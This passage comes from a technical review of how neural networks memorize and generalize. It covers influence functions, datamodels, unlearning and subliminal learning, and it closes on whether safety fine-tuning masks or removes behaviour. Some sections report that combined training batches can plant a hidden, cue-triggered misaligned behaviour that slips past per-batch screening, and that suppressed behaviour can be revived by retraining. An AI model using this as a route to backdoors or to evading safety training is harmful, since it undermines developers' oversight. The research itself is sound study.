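However, networks can memorize some texts much more than the average. A model with 20 million parameters, trained on far more data than it had the capacity to memorize, memorized texts with rare words the most. Of the top twenty, 17 contained passages in languages such as Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew, although the training data were mostly English. The model could reproduce one Japanese text in full after a single token. We would expect this from Feldman's argument, because mostly English data contain few similar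 texts from which the model could predict a Japanese sentence.

The researchers trained hundreds of models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters. They used the larger ones to test a formula that predicts how well an outsider can tell, from a model's loss on a text, whether the text was in the training data. The predictions were mostly within 1.5 points of the measured score. The formula implies that for the average text in a modern language model's training data, an outsider using this method would do no better than guessing.

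### A smaller constant

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, used the same general method and got only 0.785 bits per parameter. Their experiment differed in several ways that would be expected to lower the result:

- **What counts as stored.** Each example had four random input tokens and one random label, and only the label counted towards the total. A label was worth about 6.8 bits. The model had to tell the inputs apart to find the right label, but got no credit for any information it held about them. Morris and colleagues counted whole sequences.
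- **Pressure against memorizing.** Song and Ye used dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network during training, and strong weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights. Both make it harder to hold on to arbitrary details.
- **Size and training.** Their capacity measurements used models with only about 5,600 to 20,700 parameters. Training ended after at most 5,000 passes through at most 9,300 examples, or earlier if the loss stopped improving. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps, with 2,048 sequences in each.

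Numerical precision can't explain the gap, because Song and Ye used 32 bits per parameter, which slightly raised capacity in the other experiment. The comparison shows that bits per parameter depends on the network, the training procedure and how researchers count, though not how much each difference contributed. Both figures measure what training achieved, so a better procedure might store more. At the lower rate, the one-billion-parameter model would hold about 98 megabytes, which makes separate records even less plausible.

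### Whether memorization comes first

Song and Ye wanted to use the constant to explain grokking, the delayed jump from memorizing to generalizing. They trained small models on division modulo a prime and measured how long each took to become accurate on unseen problems. They also measured how long a model of the same size took to memorize random labels with the same information content.

Memorizing was much faster when the data filled less of the model's capacity. A fitted curve puts it at about 37 passes through the data when the labels fill a tenth of the capacity, and about 3,100 when they fill half. Small models generalized before they had time to memorize, even when they had enough capacity to memorize everything. In larger models, memorizing became faster than generalizing, and grokking appeared. Across ten primes, the model size at which memorizing became faster had a rank correlation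 of 0.988 with the size at which grokking began, although grokking typically began at a size about 32% smaller.

Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, dispute the idea that language models generalize only after their memory is full. They trained small models on an artificial language with 60 words in six groups of ten. Every sentence had one word from each group. Five groups always came in the same order, and the sixth came either at the beginning or at the end. A model that has learned nothing needs 6 × log₂ 60 = 35.44 bits to encode a sentence. A model that has learned the grammar perfectly, but has memorized nothing about which sentences were in the training data, needs 1 + 6 × log₂ 10 = 20.93 bits. If a model needs fewer than 20.93 bits for a training sentence, it must have memorized something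 about that sentence.

In all three models tested, the loss on training sentences and unseen sentences fell together towards 20.93 bits from the start of training. The two larger models only later went below that level on training sentences, while their loss on unseen sentences rose. The smallest model stayed near 20.93 bits on both.

These results conflict less with those of Morris and colleagues than they appear to, because Wang and colleagues followed individual models during training, whereas the capacity experiments mainly compared trained models that had received different amounts of data. A model can learn general patterns early in training and still end up using most of its capacity to store details of individual examples, if the dataset is small and training continues long enough.

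### Separating recitation from reasoning

If a network contains both memorized details and general mechanisms, it may be possible to remove one and keep the other. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried this in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* using curvature, which measures how sharply the loss bends upwards when the weights move in a given direction.

For a single memorized text, some directions in weight space have very high curvature, since a small change in the weights along them stops the network from reciting the text. But these directions differ from text to text. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 50 for one text and zero for 999 others, and another has a curvature of 1 for all thousand. Averaged over the texts, the first has a curvature of 0.05 and the second a curvature of 1. Averaging therefore makes directions that serve a single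 text look almost flat compared with directions that many texts share.

The method splits a table of weights into components. It estimates each component's average curvature from the activations entering the table and the gradients leaving it, then keeps the components with the highest curvature and deletes the rest. Merullo and colleagues applied it to three layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model, and kept enough components to account for 60% of the total curvature.

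Before the edit, the model reproduced 99.9% of a set of memorized training passages word for word. Afterwards it reproduced 3.4%. On famous historical quotations, the figure fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. A competing method, which had to be trained on examples of memorized text, left it at 60%. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, and its effects on other abilities varied widely:

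| Ability | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts without a text | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized passages | 3–16% |

The edited model kept most of its accuracy on common facts, such as a country's largest city, but lost much more on rarer ones, such as the names of company chief executives. In one word problem about sheep, it wrote out exactly the same reasoning as the original model, then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

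The clearest result came from an image classifier trained with random labels on 10% of its pictures. Before the edit, it gave the random label for 81.6% of those pictures and the true label for 10.5%. After the edit, it gave the random label for 3.5% and the true label for 66.5%. Its accuracy on new pictures rose from 67% to 71.7%. So the network had already learned enough to classify most of the mislabelled pictures correctly, but the memorized labels had overridden what it learned.

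These experiments are strong evidence against the idea that networks do everything by recitation. They are weaker evidence against a superposed memory, because a sum over examples can also contain some directions that come from a single example and others to which thousands contribute. The edit would remove the first kind and keep the second. The damage to arithmetic also doesn't prove that the model had memorized the answers. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that uncommon directions might also carry a precise and sophisticated mechanism. They don't claim to have erased the memories completely, and they expect that further training could bring them back.

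### Pictures assembled from training patches

The best case for the exemplar view comes from image generators. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into a picture in many small steps. At each step, it has to output the direction in which the current noisy picture x would become more probable. For a finite set of training pictures xᵢ, mathematicians can write down the ideal answer:

direction(x) = (1/σ²) Σᵢ wᵢ(x) (s xᵢ − x)

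Here σ² is the current amount of noise and s is a factor that shrinks the training pictures as the noise grows. The weight wᵢ(x) is proportional to e^(−|x − s xᵢ|²/2σ²), and the weights add up to one. This is a sum over the training examples, weighted by similarity as measured by ordinary distance between pixels, and it can be computed without training a network.

But a model that followed this formula exactly could never produce anything new. As the noisy picture gets closer to one training picture, the formula gives that training picture more weight and moves the noisy picture more strongly toward it, so the process always ends with a copy.

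*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) explains why real generators don't simply copy their training pictures. A convolutional network changes each pixel according to a small patch around it, and applies the same rule everywhere in the picture. Kamb and Ganguli derived the best possible model under these two restrictions. It uses the same formula with patches in place of whole pictures, comparing each pixel's surroundings with every patch of every training picture, from any position. Distant parts of the image can therefore follow different training pictures, which makes the result a mosaic of training patches.

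They illustrate this with a training set of two pictures, one all black and one all white, and patches of three pixels by three. In a finished image, every pixel must have the majority colour of the patch around it. Stripes two pixels wide meet this condition because six of the nine pixels in the patch around any black pixel are black, whereas with stripes one pixel wide only three are. The model can therefore generate a striped picture, although neither training picture contains a stripe.

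Kamb and Ganguli ran their formula and trained networks from the same starting noise and compared the resulting images one by one. On each of four datasets, the formula typically accounted for 94% to 96% of the variation in the output of the type of network it matched best. It also reproduced the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. Late in the process the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so each part of the image is generated without information about how many legs have formed elsewhere.

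This nearly passes the test that Domingos's theorem fails, because the measure of similarity is known before training. The researchers used the trained networks only to find how the patch size changes from step to step. For these networks, a weighted memory of training patches predicts individual outputs, including outputs that resemble no training picture as a whole.

The theory works less well for networks with attention, which can relate distant parts of a picture. For one such network, the patch formula accounted for about 77% of the variation, compared with 48% for the formula that uses whole pictures. In many cases the network seemed to have extracted a coherent object from the predicted mosaic, and the patch theory doesn't explain that coherence. Language models rely heavily on attention, so we can't assume they assemble their answers in the same way. The pictures were also small and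 simple, such as handwritten digits and items of clothing.

### Memorizers that seem to learn abstractions

Kamb and Ganguli matched the networks' outputs but did not examine how the networks produced them. An experiment in August 2026 showed how misleading this kind of evidence can be when researchers use it to argue for the opposite view.

The dispute concerned how language models learn verbs. Jian and Manning had followed GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, as it learned which words tend to come after two classes of verbs, one including "give" and "sell" and the other "go" and "walk". The two classes became distinguishable about 50 training steps before the verbs within each class did, so Jian and Manning concluded that the model learned the abstract classes first. A simple word-counting program showed the opposite order, which seemed to confirm that GPT-2 was doing something other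 than counting words.

Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, built learners that can't form abstractions at all. Each keeps a separate tally for every verb and shares nothing between verbs. After n observations of a verb, one of these learners estimates the probability of the next word t as

P(t) = (count of t + k) / (n + k × V)

where V is the size of the vocabulary, here 1,000, and k controls how cautious the learner is. With k = 0.01, seeing a word once raises its estimated probability from 0.1% to about 9%. With k = 1, it rises only to about 0.2%.

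The researchers then applied Jian and Manning's criteria to these learners, all of which were pure memorizers. With k at 0.1 or below, differences between individual verbs appeared first in at least 98% of simulations. With k = 1, differences between the classes appeared first in 70% of simulations, and differences between individual verbs in 17%.

The reason is that the two criteria differ. Classes count as detected when a verb is closer to its own class than to the other, however small the distances. Individual verbs count as detected only when the differences within a class exceed a fixed size. A cautious learner keeps all its estimates close together for a long time, so it meets the first criterion well before the second.

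Houghton and Kapatsinski's result means that we can't determine from the order of events whether GPT-2 is a memorizer, and they don't claim that it is. Similar doubts apply to behavioural arguments for the exemplar view, because a network with learned features might also fail on an unfamiliar shape or produce output that matches a formula built from training patches.

Some behavioural tests rule out particular kinds of memorizer. In the artificial language that Wang and colleagues used, the models learned to predict word combinations that never occurred in training. A learner that kept a separate tally for each word would have had no basis for preferring those combinations to ungrammatical ones. But a memory that compares words by similarity could have predicted the new combinations from words used in similar ways, so the test does not rule out the more flexible exemplar view.

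Houghton and Kapatsinski also doubt that the two kinds of knowledge can be separated in a network. Much of what a model learns about "give" also applies to "sell", and the same weights hold both kinds of knowledge. Researchers have to edit the weights or change the training data to find out whether an answer depends on particular examples.

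## Whether outputs can be traced to single training examples

The most direct way to find out whether an answer depends on a training example is to delete the example, train again and compare the answers. In some weighted memories, each answer splits into contributions from the examples, and deleting an example subtracts its contribution. Other weighted memories don't work this way, so a network could be a weighted memory even if its answers don't split like this.

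In the loan scheme, each past loan's vote has a weight fixed in advance, so deleting a record changes the total by exactly that record's vote. In the two-weight model trained on (1, 0) with target 1 and (1, 1) with target 0, the first example's weight depends on whether the second is present. On the query (2, 1), the first example contributes 4 and the second −3, which gives 1. Subtracting the second contribution would leave 4, but a model trained from zero on the first example alone outputs 2, because the first example's weight drops from 2 to 1 when there is no second example to correct for.

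The effects of deleting examples aren't additive in this model either. Deleting the first example lowers the output by 1 and deleting the second raises it by 1, but deleting both lowers it by 1 instead of leaving it unchanged. Since this model is an exact kernel machine, a network that fails an additivity test could still be a weighted memory. The failure would be evidence only against the stronger claim that each example contributes a fixed share of the output, regardless of the other training data.

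### Influence functions

Retraining is expensive, and the result is noisy. Two networks trained on the same data from different random starts give different outputs, and that difference can hide the effect of one example. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the effect of a deletion without retraining. For a training example z, one of N, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, give the formula

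change in test loss ≈ (1/N) × ∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z with respect to the weights at the end of training, and ∇L(test) is the same gradient for the test example. H is the Hessian, a table of how fast each entry of the average training gradient changes as each weight changes, and H⁻¹ is its inverse. The ᵀ marks a dot product.

At the end of training, the examples' pulls on the weights balance. Deleting z removes one pull, so the weights move until the rest balance again. They move less in directions where the loss curves sharply, which is why the formula uses the inverse of H. The dot product then gives the resulting change in the test loss. Like the tangent kernel, the formula compares the gradients of two examples, but it does so only at the end of training and gives less weight to directions that the rest of the data strongly constrains.

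Suppose a model has one weight, and its loss on each example is half the squared distance between the weight and a target. With targets 1, 2 and 6, training sets the weight to their average, 3. Without the 6, the weight would be 1.5. The formula estimates this change by dividing the gradient for the 6, which is 3 − 6 = −3, by H, which is 1, and by the number of examples, 3. This moves the weight by −1, to 2. The direction is right, but the step is too short because the formula divides by three examples when only two remain. With 100 examples, the step would be only 1% too short.

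Bae and colleagues found that the estimates matched retraining well for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, but poorly for neural networks. Three differences caused most of the mismatch. The formula starts from the trained weights, while retraining starts afresh and may reach another solution. In practice, researchers also add a term to H to make it invertible, and this term keeps the weights near their trained values. Developers usually stop training before the examples' pulls on the weights balance, so some of the change after retraining comes from further fitting rather than from the deletion. For most networks, the error from treating a curved relationship as a straight line was at least ten times smaller than the error from these differences.

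Influence functions therefore give a reasonable estimate of a different effect, that of adjusting the trained network to fit the training example z less well while changing its other predictions as little as possible.

### Datamodels

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, measured the effect of deletion by training 300,000 networks, each on a random half of the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10. For each test picture, they then fitted a linear formula, which they call a datamodel:

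predicted output = θ₀ + Σⱼ θⱼ × (1 if training picture j was included, 0 if not)

The output is the network's score for the right class minus its highest score for a wrong one. The coefficient θⱼ estimates how much picture j adds to the output, and the fitting procedure favours formulas in which few pictures matter. The datamodel's input is the list of which pictures were included, not the pictures themselves.

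On new random halves of the training set, the predictions correlated above 0.99 with the actual output, averaged over 100 networks. The researchers also removed sets of 10 to 1,280 pictures, many of them chosen because they mattered to the test picture. The predicted and actual changes in output had a rank correlation of 0.98 on CIFAR-10 and 0.94 on a collection of satellite images.

Some answers depended on a small number of training examples. For about half of the 300 test pictures examined, removing 250 or fewer chosen training pictures was enough to make networks misclassify the test picture on average. For a fifth, removing fewer than 40 was enough. The training pictures with the largest coefficients usually looked like the test picture.

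These are probably the best results the exemplar view has for image classifiers. Similar training pictures push an answer up or down, and their effects nearly add. But a datamodel describes how the training procedure responds to its data and contains no information about what the trained network computes. The effects would also be roughly additive if each picture of a cat slightly strengthened a shared detector for cat faces.

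A picture's coefficient also depends on the size of the training subsets, because a picture matters less when more others can take its place. Datamodels fitted to random subsets of other sizes, such as a tenth or three quarters of the data, still predicted well, but each was better for some kinds of deletion and worse for others.

### Differentiating through a training run

A datamodel predicts the average behaviour of many networks, whereas *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) predicts how deleting examples would have changed one particular network. It fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples, so that only the data can change the result. It gives every example an importance weight, which is normally 1 and becomes 0 if the example is deleted. It then works backwards through the whole training run to compute exactly how fast the final output would change with each importance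 weight. The predicted effect of deleting a set of examples is the sum of their rates, with the sign reversed.

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) describes a method for predicting a model's loss after some of its training examples are deleted. For an image classifier with a random 1% of the training data deleted, predicted and actual losses had a correlation of 0.96, while earlier methods reached 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a small Google language model fine-tuned on instructions, the correlation was 0.97, and the earlier methods did no better than guessing. One calculation takes three to five times as much compute as training the model and covers a single query, but it yields predictions for every possible set of deletions.

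Accuracy fell as the researchers deleted more of the data, up to 20% of it. They attribute this to curvature, meaning that the output doesn't change at a constant rate as examples are removed, so a straight line fits only when little data is missing.

The 0.97 result shows that this training procedure responds smoothly to small changes in its data. It doesn't prove that examples contribute separately, because almost any smooth function looks like a straight line over a short enough range. The procedure could respond this way whether or not the network had learned features. The method applies to many standard training procedures only after someone modifies them to respond smoothly.

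### Which documents a language model draws on

Retraining a large language model thousands of times is impractical, so researchers use influence functions, which estimate how each training example affects an output without retraining. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied them to models with up to 52 billion parameters. In small models, the most influential texts tended to share words with the query, while in larger ones they more often shared its theme. Influence was also spread over many texts, which counts against the idea that models recite a handful of sources. But when the researchers swapped the order of the key phrases in a text, its influence dropped almost to zero, although a person would learn the same fact from either version.

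*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis et al., 2024) examined which pretraining documents influenced two models' answers to factual questions and to simple mathematical ones. The models had 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and the documents came from 2.5 billion tokens of pretraining text. Each factual question had its own set of influential documents, which often contained the answer. For the mathematical questions, a document that influenced one answer tended to influence the answers to other questions of the same type. These documents rarely contained the answer, but many demonstrated the method, for example as a formula or code.

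The factual results resemble lookup, so they favour the exemplar view. The reasoning results fit better with the feature-learning view, in which many documents help build one mechanism that the model applies to new numbers. They also agree with the weight-editing experiments of Merullo and colleagues, in which reasoning survived an edit that destroyed recitation and damaged recall of rare facts. However, a superposed memory could still produce both the factual and the reasoning results, just as it could produce the results of those experiments.

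It is less clear how far to trust these rankings. Both studies approximated H with EK-FAC, one of the two earlier methods that did no better than guessing on Gemma-2B. That test was demanding because deleting random examples changes the loss very little, and the highest-ranked documents may have effects that are easier to detect. EK-FAC is also meant to answer the question Bae and colleagues identified, not to predict the result of retraining. But neither study repeated the pretraining of its large models without the top-ranked documents, so the contrast between facts and reasoning is more credible than any claim that a given document caused a given answer.

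### Deleting examples by subtraction

Many unlearning methods raise a network's loss on certain examples to try to make it behave as if it had never seen them, but nobody knows how far to raise the loss. It should hardly change on a typical picture but rise a lot on an unusual one.

Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, get the missing targets from datamodels. To predict the output on x without the examples in a set F, they simply subtract:

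output without F = current output on x − Σ (coefficients for x of the examples in F)

In the most practical test of additivity so far, researchers subtracted the contributions of deleted pictures from a network's outputs and compared the results with the outputs of 100 networks retrained without those pictures. The results supported additivity on CIFAR-10 and part of ImageNet, where the two sets of outputs had almost the same distribution for nearly every picture.

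Subtraction changes only the predictions, so Georgiev and colleagues then fine-tuned the network to produce the corrected outputs. When they used outputs from retrained networks as targets, fine-tuning took less than 5% of the computation of full retraining. Datamodel targets worked nearly as well, although estimating the datamodels requires training thousands of networks first. The fine-tuned network still differed from a retrained one on some pictures, mostly ones meant to stay in the training set. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning undid some of the overfitting to those pictures.

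Subtracting only each example's effect on its own prediction (Feldman's memorization score) worked as well as the full datamodel for randomly chosen deletions, because two random pictures are rarely closely related. When the deleted pictures were related, it failed on the hardest cases. Similar pictures help the model predict one another, so a method that scores each picture separately misses part of the effect of deleting several together.

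The experiment supports additivity for small deletions from the training sets of image classifiers, but it doesn't show that the network's weights contain separable entries. The coefficients come from retraining, so they already include changes in the influence of the remaining examples. The researchers had to fine-tune the network because they had no stored term to remove from its weights.

### Similarity without shared meaning

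If an output comes from similar training examples, which examples those are depends on how one measures similarity. In *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025) replaced the final part of an image classifier with a vote among the ten or so training pictures whose activations were closest to the query's. On CIFAR-10, the vote was about as accurate as the network with activations from the 16th or 19th of its 20 convolutional layers, and much less accurate with those from the 15th. For a picture of a blue car, the closest training pictures in early layers had similar colours, while those in deep layers showed vehicles, some of which looked quite different.

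A vote among similar stored examples can replace the last part of the network, but only after earlier layers have computed the features that make the right examples similar. The vote also doesn't show which examples the answer depends on, because if someone deleted one neighbour, another could take its place.

A training example can also be similar to an output in ways a person would not notice. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered an effect they called subliminal learning. They instructed a language model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything other than numbers, then fine-tuned a second copy of the model, the student, on the rest. The student then named owls as its favourite animal more often than before. The effect appeared mainly when teacher and student started from the same model.

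A short calculation shows why the shared start matters. Let K be the tangent kernel between a list of numbers and a question about animals, at the shared starting weights. Suppose the teacher takes one small training step that raises its output on the animal question by moving its weights a distance a along the gradient for that question. Its output on the list then changes by a × K. The student now takes a step, with learning rate η, to copy the teacher's output on the list. It moves along the gradient for the list, in proportion to a × K, and this changes its own output on the animal question by

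η × a × K × K = η × a × K²

If the teacher and student start from the same weights, the formula squares the kernel value K, so the sign of K doesn't matter. If K is −0.3, for example, the teacher's output on the list falls, and copying that fall raises the student's output on the animal question by 0.09 × η × a. If the two models start from different weights, the formula multiplies two different kernel values, which may have opposite signs, and the trait is as likely to weaken as to grow.

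Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, derive this result for networks with several outputs. In their test case, a teacher network is trained on handwritten digits and has some extra outputs unrelated to the digits. A student network learns to copy only those extra outputs, on images of random noise. The student never sees a digit or a label, yet it classifies digits much better than chance. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the same argument in terms of weights. If a training step points even partly toward the teacher's weights, a small enough step brings the student's weights closer to them.

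*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) stresses that the argument guarantees only the first step. A long run could drift away from the trait, though the digit experiment's did not. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) found that the student's gradients stayed weakly aligned with the trait throughout training, and that this alignment contributed to the result.

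For language models, the best evidence concerns features. In most of these experiments the teacher differs from the student only in its instruction, not its weights, so the calculation doesn't apply directly. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that the instruction acts much like adding one fixed direction to the teacher's activations, and that fine-tuning on the numbers gives the student a similar direction. Resetting the student's activations along that direction removed over half of the acquired preference. When they removed the direction from the teacher before it wrote the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference. The trait also transferred with Adam but not with plain gradient descent, which the simple calculation doesn't explain.

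The effect is fragile. Shuffling the numbers within the answers destroys it, according to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026). In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trace the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to each table of weights. The effect was strongest with add-ons of intermediate size and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on context: one student named wolves 50.4% of the time when the test began with the same standing instructions as the training data and 12.9% without them, compared with 8.9% before training. However, *Subliminal Steering* (2026) cites work by Feng in which the trait passed to the student at every add-on size, given a suitable learning rate and amount of data.

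The exemplar view can explain how training on lists of numbers affects a model's answers about owls, using the tangent kernel as its measure of similarity. The feature-learning view explains what the student model acquires, which is a single direction with a meaning. Someone who searched the training data for the source of the student's preference for owls would find thousands of number lists, none of which mention owls.

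### Clean data that strengthen a bad effect

Adding harmless training examples can strengthen the effect of harmful ones. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small language models on examples that were associated with an unwanted trait and all shared a cue. On their own, these examples had little or no effect. After the researchers added clean examples of the same kind of task, without the cue or the trait, the model showed the trait whenever the cue was present. If each example had a fixed share in the output, the clean examples could only have diluted the effect of the harmful ones.

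In a harmless version, the trait was answering in German. A model trained on the first set alone never answered in German, even with as many training steps as the largest mixture needed. With clean data added, it answered in German to 72% of the prompts containing the cue and to none of the others. In another version, the rate of misaligned answers under the cue rose from 6.7% to 15.7%, compared with 4.3% before any fine-tuning. Unrelated clean data had a weaker effect or none.

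Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression model, and a model with two weights shows the idea. The first entry of the input stands for the task and the second for the cue. Training from zero on the single example (2, 1) with target 1 gives weights of (0.4, 0.2), so most of the trait attaches to the task, and the cue alone, (0, 1), gives an output of 0.2. If we add a clean example, (2, 0) with target 0, the only weights that fit both examples are (0, 1), which raises the cue-alone output to 1.

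The clean example has a dot product of zero with that query, so its own term in the weighted sum is zero. It raises the output fivefold solely by increasing the other example's weight from 0.2 to 1. The dilution result therefore shows that an example's effect can change from one dataset to another. It doesn't refute the exemplar view, because the sum over examples is still exact and the kernel never changes.

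The regression model doesn't explain why a large enough set of the original examples could sometimes teach the trait without any clean data, and the experiments covered only two small language models and a digit classifier. But the experiments are enough to undermine the common safety practice of testing each batch of training data separately. A developer could find two batches harmless this way and still produce a model with a hidden bad behaviour by training on them together.

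## What each view predicts about fine-tuning

Safety training starts from a network that already produces the unwanted answers. Domingos's theorem covers this case, with only the meaning of the term b changed, because the proof works from any starting weights, whether random or pretrained.

### The pretrained model as a starting term

For a fine-tuned model, the path formula becomes

output after fine-tuning = output of the pretrained model − Σᵢ ∫ Lᵢ′ Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt

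The sum runs over the fine-tuning examples alone, and the pretrained model enters whole as the term b.

Safety training may be able to remove a behavior, although the formula, read literally, suggests that it can only mask it. In the formula, the pretrained model's plan for robbing a bank is in b, training on refusals adds terms that outweigh it, and no term ever leaves the sum. But the formula records how an output came about, while the network keeps only the resulting weights. A bank account with one deposit of £100 and one withdrawal of £100 has the same balance as an unused account, even though its statement lists two transactions. Likewise, if the new terms cancel the old ones exactly, there may be nothing left to revive.

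Domingos notes that a penalty on the weights, such as weight decay, adds a term to b that does not come from any training example. Weight decay can therefore make old behaviour fade even when no example opposes it.

### Suppression with a fixed kernel

A linear model with two weights has a fixed kernel, the dot product of two inputs. If pretraining leaves the weights at (1, 1) and any nonzero output is unwanted, the model gives an unwanted output of 1 on both (1, 0) and (0, 1).

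A developer who knows only about the first input, (1, 0), trains the model to output 0 on it. Each step subtracts a multiple of (1, 0) from the weights, which settle at (0, 1). The output on (1, 0) is now 0, but the output on (0, 1) is still 1, because its dot product with the only safety example is zero. In the path formula, the pretrained model contributes x₁ + x₂ to the output on a query (x₁, x₂), and the safety example contributes −x₁, which leaves x₂.

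Now someone retrains the safety-trained model on (1, 1) with target 2, its original output for that input. It currently outputs 1, so training only has to add half of (1, 1) to its weights, which end at (0.5, 1.5). A model that never had the behaviour starts at (0, 0) and needs all of (1, 1) added, so its weights move twice as far. Retraining also raises the safety-trained model's output on (1, 0) from 0 to 0.5, although that input was not in the retraining data.

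This head start is smaller when measured in training steps than in distance. With half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.1, each step removes a fifth of the remaining error. The suppressed model starts half as far away, but it needs 21 steps to bring its error down to 0.01, only three fewer than the other model. The revived output on (1, 0) is also weak evidence that anything survived there, because the model that started from (0, 0) ends at (1, 1) and outputs 1 on that input, which is more than the suppressed model does. The retraining example itself teaches part of the behaviour. Deeb and Roger avoided this problem by choosing facts that can't be guessed from one another.

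If the developer trains on both (1, 0) and (0, 1) with target 0, the weights go to (0, 0). The path formula still includes the pretrained model and two corrections, but training has removed what the model had learned. Its weights are now the same as those of a model that never learned anything, so any later training will affect both models identically.

With a fixed kernel, the safety examples have to cover every direction along which the old behaviour lies, and n examples can correct the output along at most n directions. They also correct some directions much faster than others. Kowsher and Chen (2026), in *Where You Backpropagate Matters*, measured how the tangent kernel's strength is distributed across directions in three language models, the largest being LLaMA-3-8B. When training went through a single token position, the effective number of directions (the kernel's total strength divided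 by that of its strongest direction) was between 1.5 and 5.2. If the kernel stays fixed, safety training will quickly suppress the parts of the behaviour that lie along those few strong directions, but any parts along the weak ones will last much longer.

### Suppression with a learned feature

Training can remove the output of the network y = u × v × x without removing the feature that produced it. Here v represents a learned feature, and u is the readout, the weight that turns the feature into an output. The network starts with u = 1 and v = 2, so it outputs an unwanted 2 on x = 1, and is then trained on that input with target 0.

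As in the earlier three-weight network, gradient flow conserves a difference of squares, here u² − v², which starts at −3. The output is zero only if u or v is zero, and v can't be zero because u² would then equal −3. Training therefore ends with u = 0 and v = √3 ≈ 1.73. The feature keeps 87% of its strength, but no behavioural test can find the old behaviour because the output is zero on every input.

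If both weights had started at √2, the output would also have been 2, but the conserved quantity would have been zero. Both weights would then have shrunk towards 0 together, and the feature would have disappeared along with the output.

Removal is much slower than masking in this network. The speed depends on the tangent kernel, which at x = 1 is u² + v². In the unequal network, the kernel never drops below 3, and the output falls from 2 to 0.01 in about 1.7 units of gradient-flow time. In the equal network, the kernel shrinks with the output, and the same fall takes about 50 units. Both weights are then 0.1, the same as in a new network initialized at those values. Retrained with target 2, the equal network takes about 2.1 units to reach an output of 1.9, while the unequal, masked network takes about 0.7. With a fixed kernel, so small a difference in starting outputs could not produce this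 gap.

The imbalance can also go the other way. With u = 2 and v = 1, training ends with u at about 1.73 and v at 0. A probe that looks for the feature in the activation v × x finds nothing, because the activation is zero on every input. But the kernel is again 3, so even a network with two weights can fail the probe and still relearn just as fast as when the feature survived.

Adding a second input entry shows how suppression and revival spread from one input to another. A network that computes u times the dot product of v and x, with u = 1 and v = (2, 2), outputs 2 on both (1, 0) and (0, 1). Training only on (1, 0) with target 0 brings u to 0 and v to about (1.73, 2). The output on (0, 1) also falls to 0, even though the two inputs are orthogonal, because both outputs depend on the same readout weight u. Retraining only on (0, 1) with target 2 then raises u to about 0.91, which brings the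 output on (1, 0) back up to about 1.58. In a linear model with weights (2, 2), training on either input would leave the output on the other unchanged.

In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) analyzed a larger network of this kind, in which every input entry has its own feature weights and readouts. After pretraining, they reset the network's output to zero but kept its feature weights, much as masking does. They found that the conserved imbalance between layers determines how much fine-tuning depends on what pretraining learned. If the feature weights start out very small compared with the readouts, and the readouts are then reset to zero, fine-tuning does not use the pretrained features. If the feature weights are relatively large, fine-tuning reuses them almost unchanged.

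Suppose pretraining, from very small and equal weights, gave two entries the overall weights 3 and 1, and the researchers' reset then took the output to zero. Their formula predicts that fine-tuning on the single example (1, 1) with target 1 would set the entries to 0.75 and 0.25. A linear model starting from zero would set them to 0.5 each. The first task therefore still affects the solution to the second, even though the reset removed its effect on the network's outputs.

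The balance between layers also matters in deep networks. Anguita and colleagues pretrained an image classifier on 98 categories and fine-tuned it on two others, repeating this for fifty random pairs. Smaller starting weights in the early layers improved accuracy on the new categories. They did not test how well networks lose old abilities, so the link to suppression rests on the mathematics.

### Where the predictions differ

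Each view allows both masking and removal, so finding either in a real network would not settle which view is right. The views differ on more specific points if the exemplar view requires a kernel fixed before any training. If the kernel can change freely, the exemplar view predicts whatever the feature-learning view predicts.

| Question | Kernel fixed before training | Learned features |
|---|---|---|
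| Does suppression spread to dissimilar inputs? | Only as far as the original similarity reaches | Yes, if the inputs share a learned feature or readout |
| Does the behaviour return faster than a new model learns it? | Only if the outputs on the retraining examples are already closer to the target | Yes, if a feature or readout survived, even when the outputs start out equal |
| Do representations survive? | Yes, but they are the ones the untrained network had | They may survive or disappear, depending on the balance between layers |
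| What does longer training do once the behaviour has stopped? | Very little without weight decay | Weight decay or random drift can wear the feature away |
| Does the order of the data matter? | Not in the end, if training keeps returning to all the examples until it fits them | Yes, because early data can decide which features later training uses |

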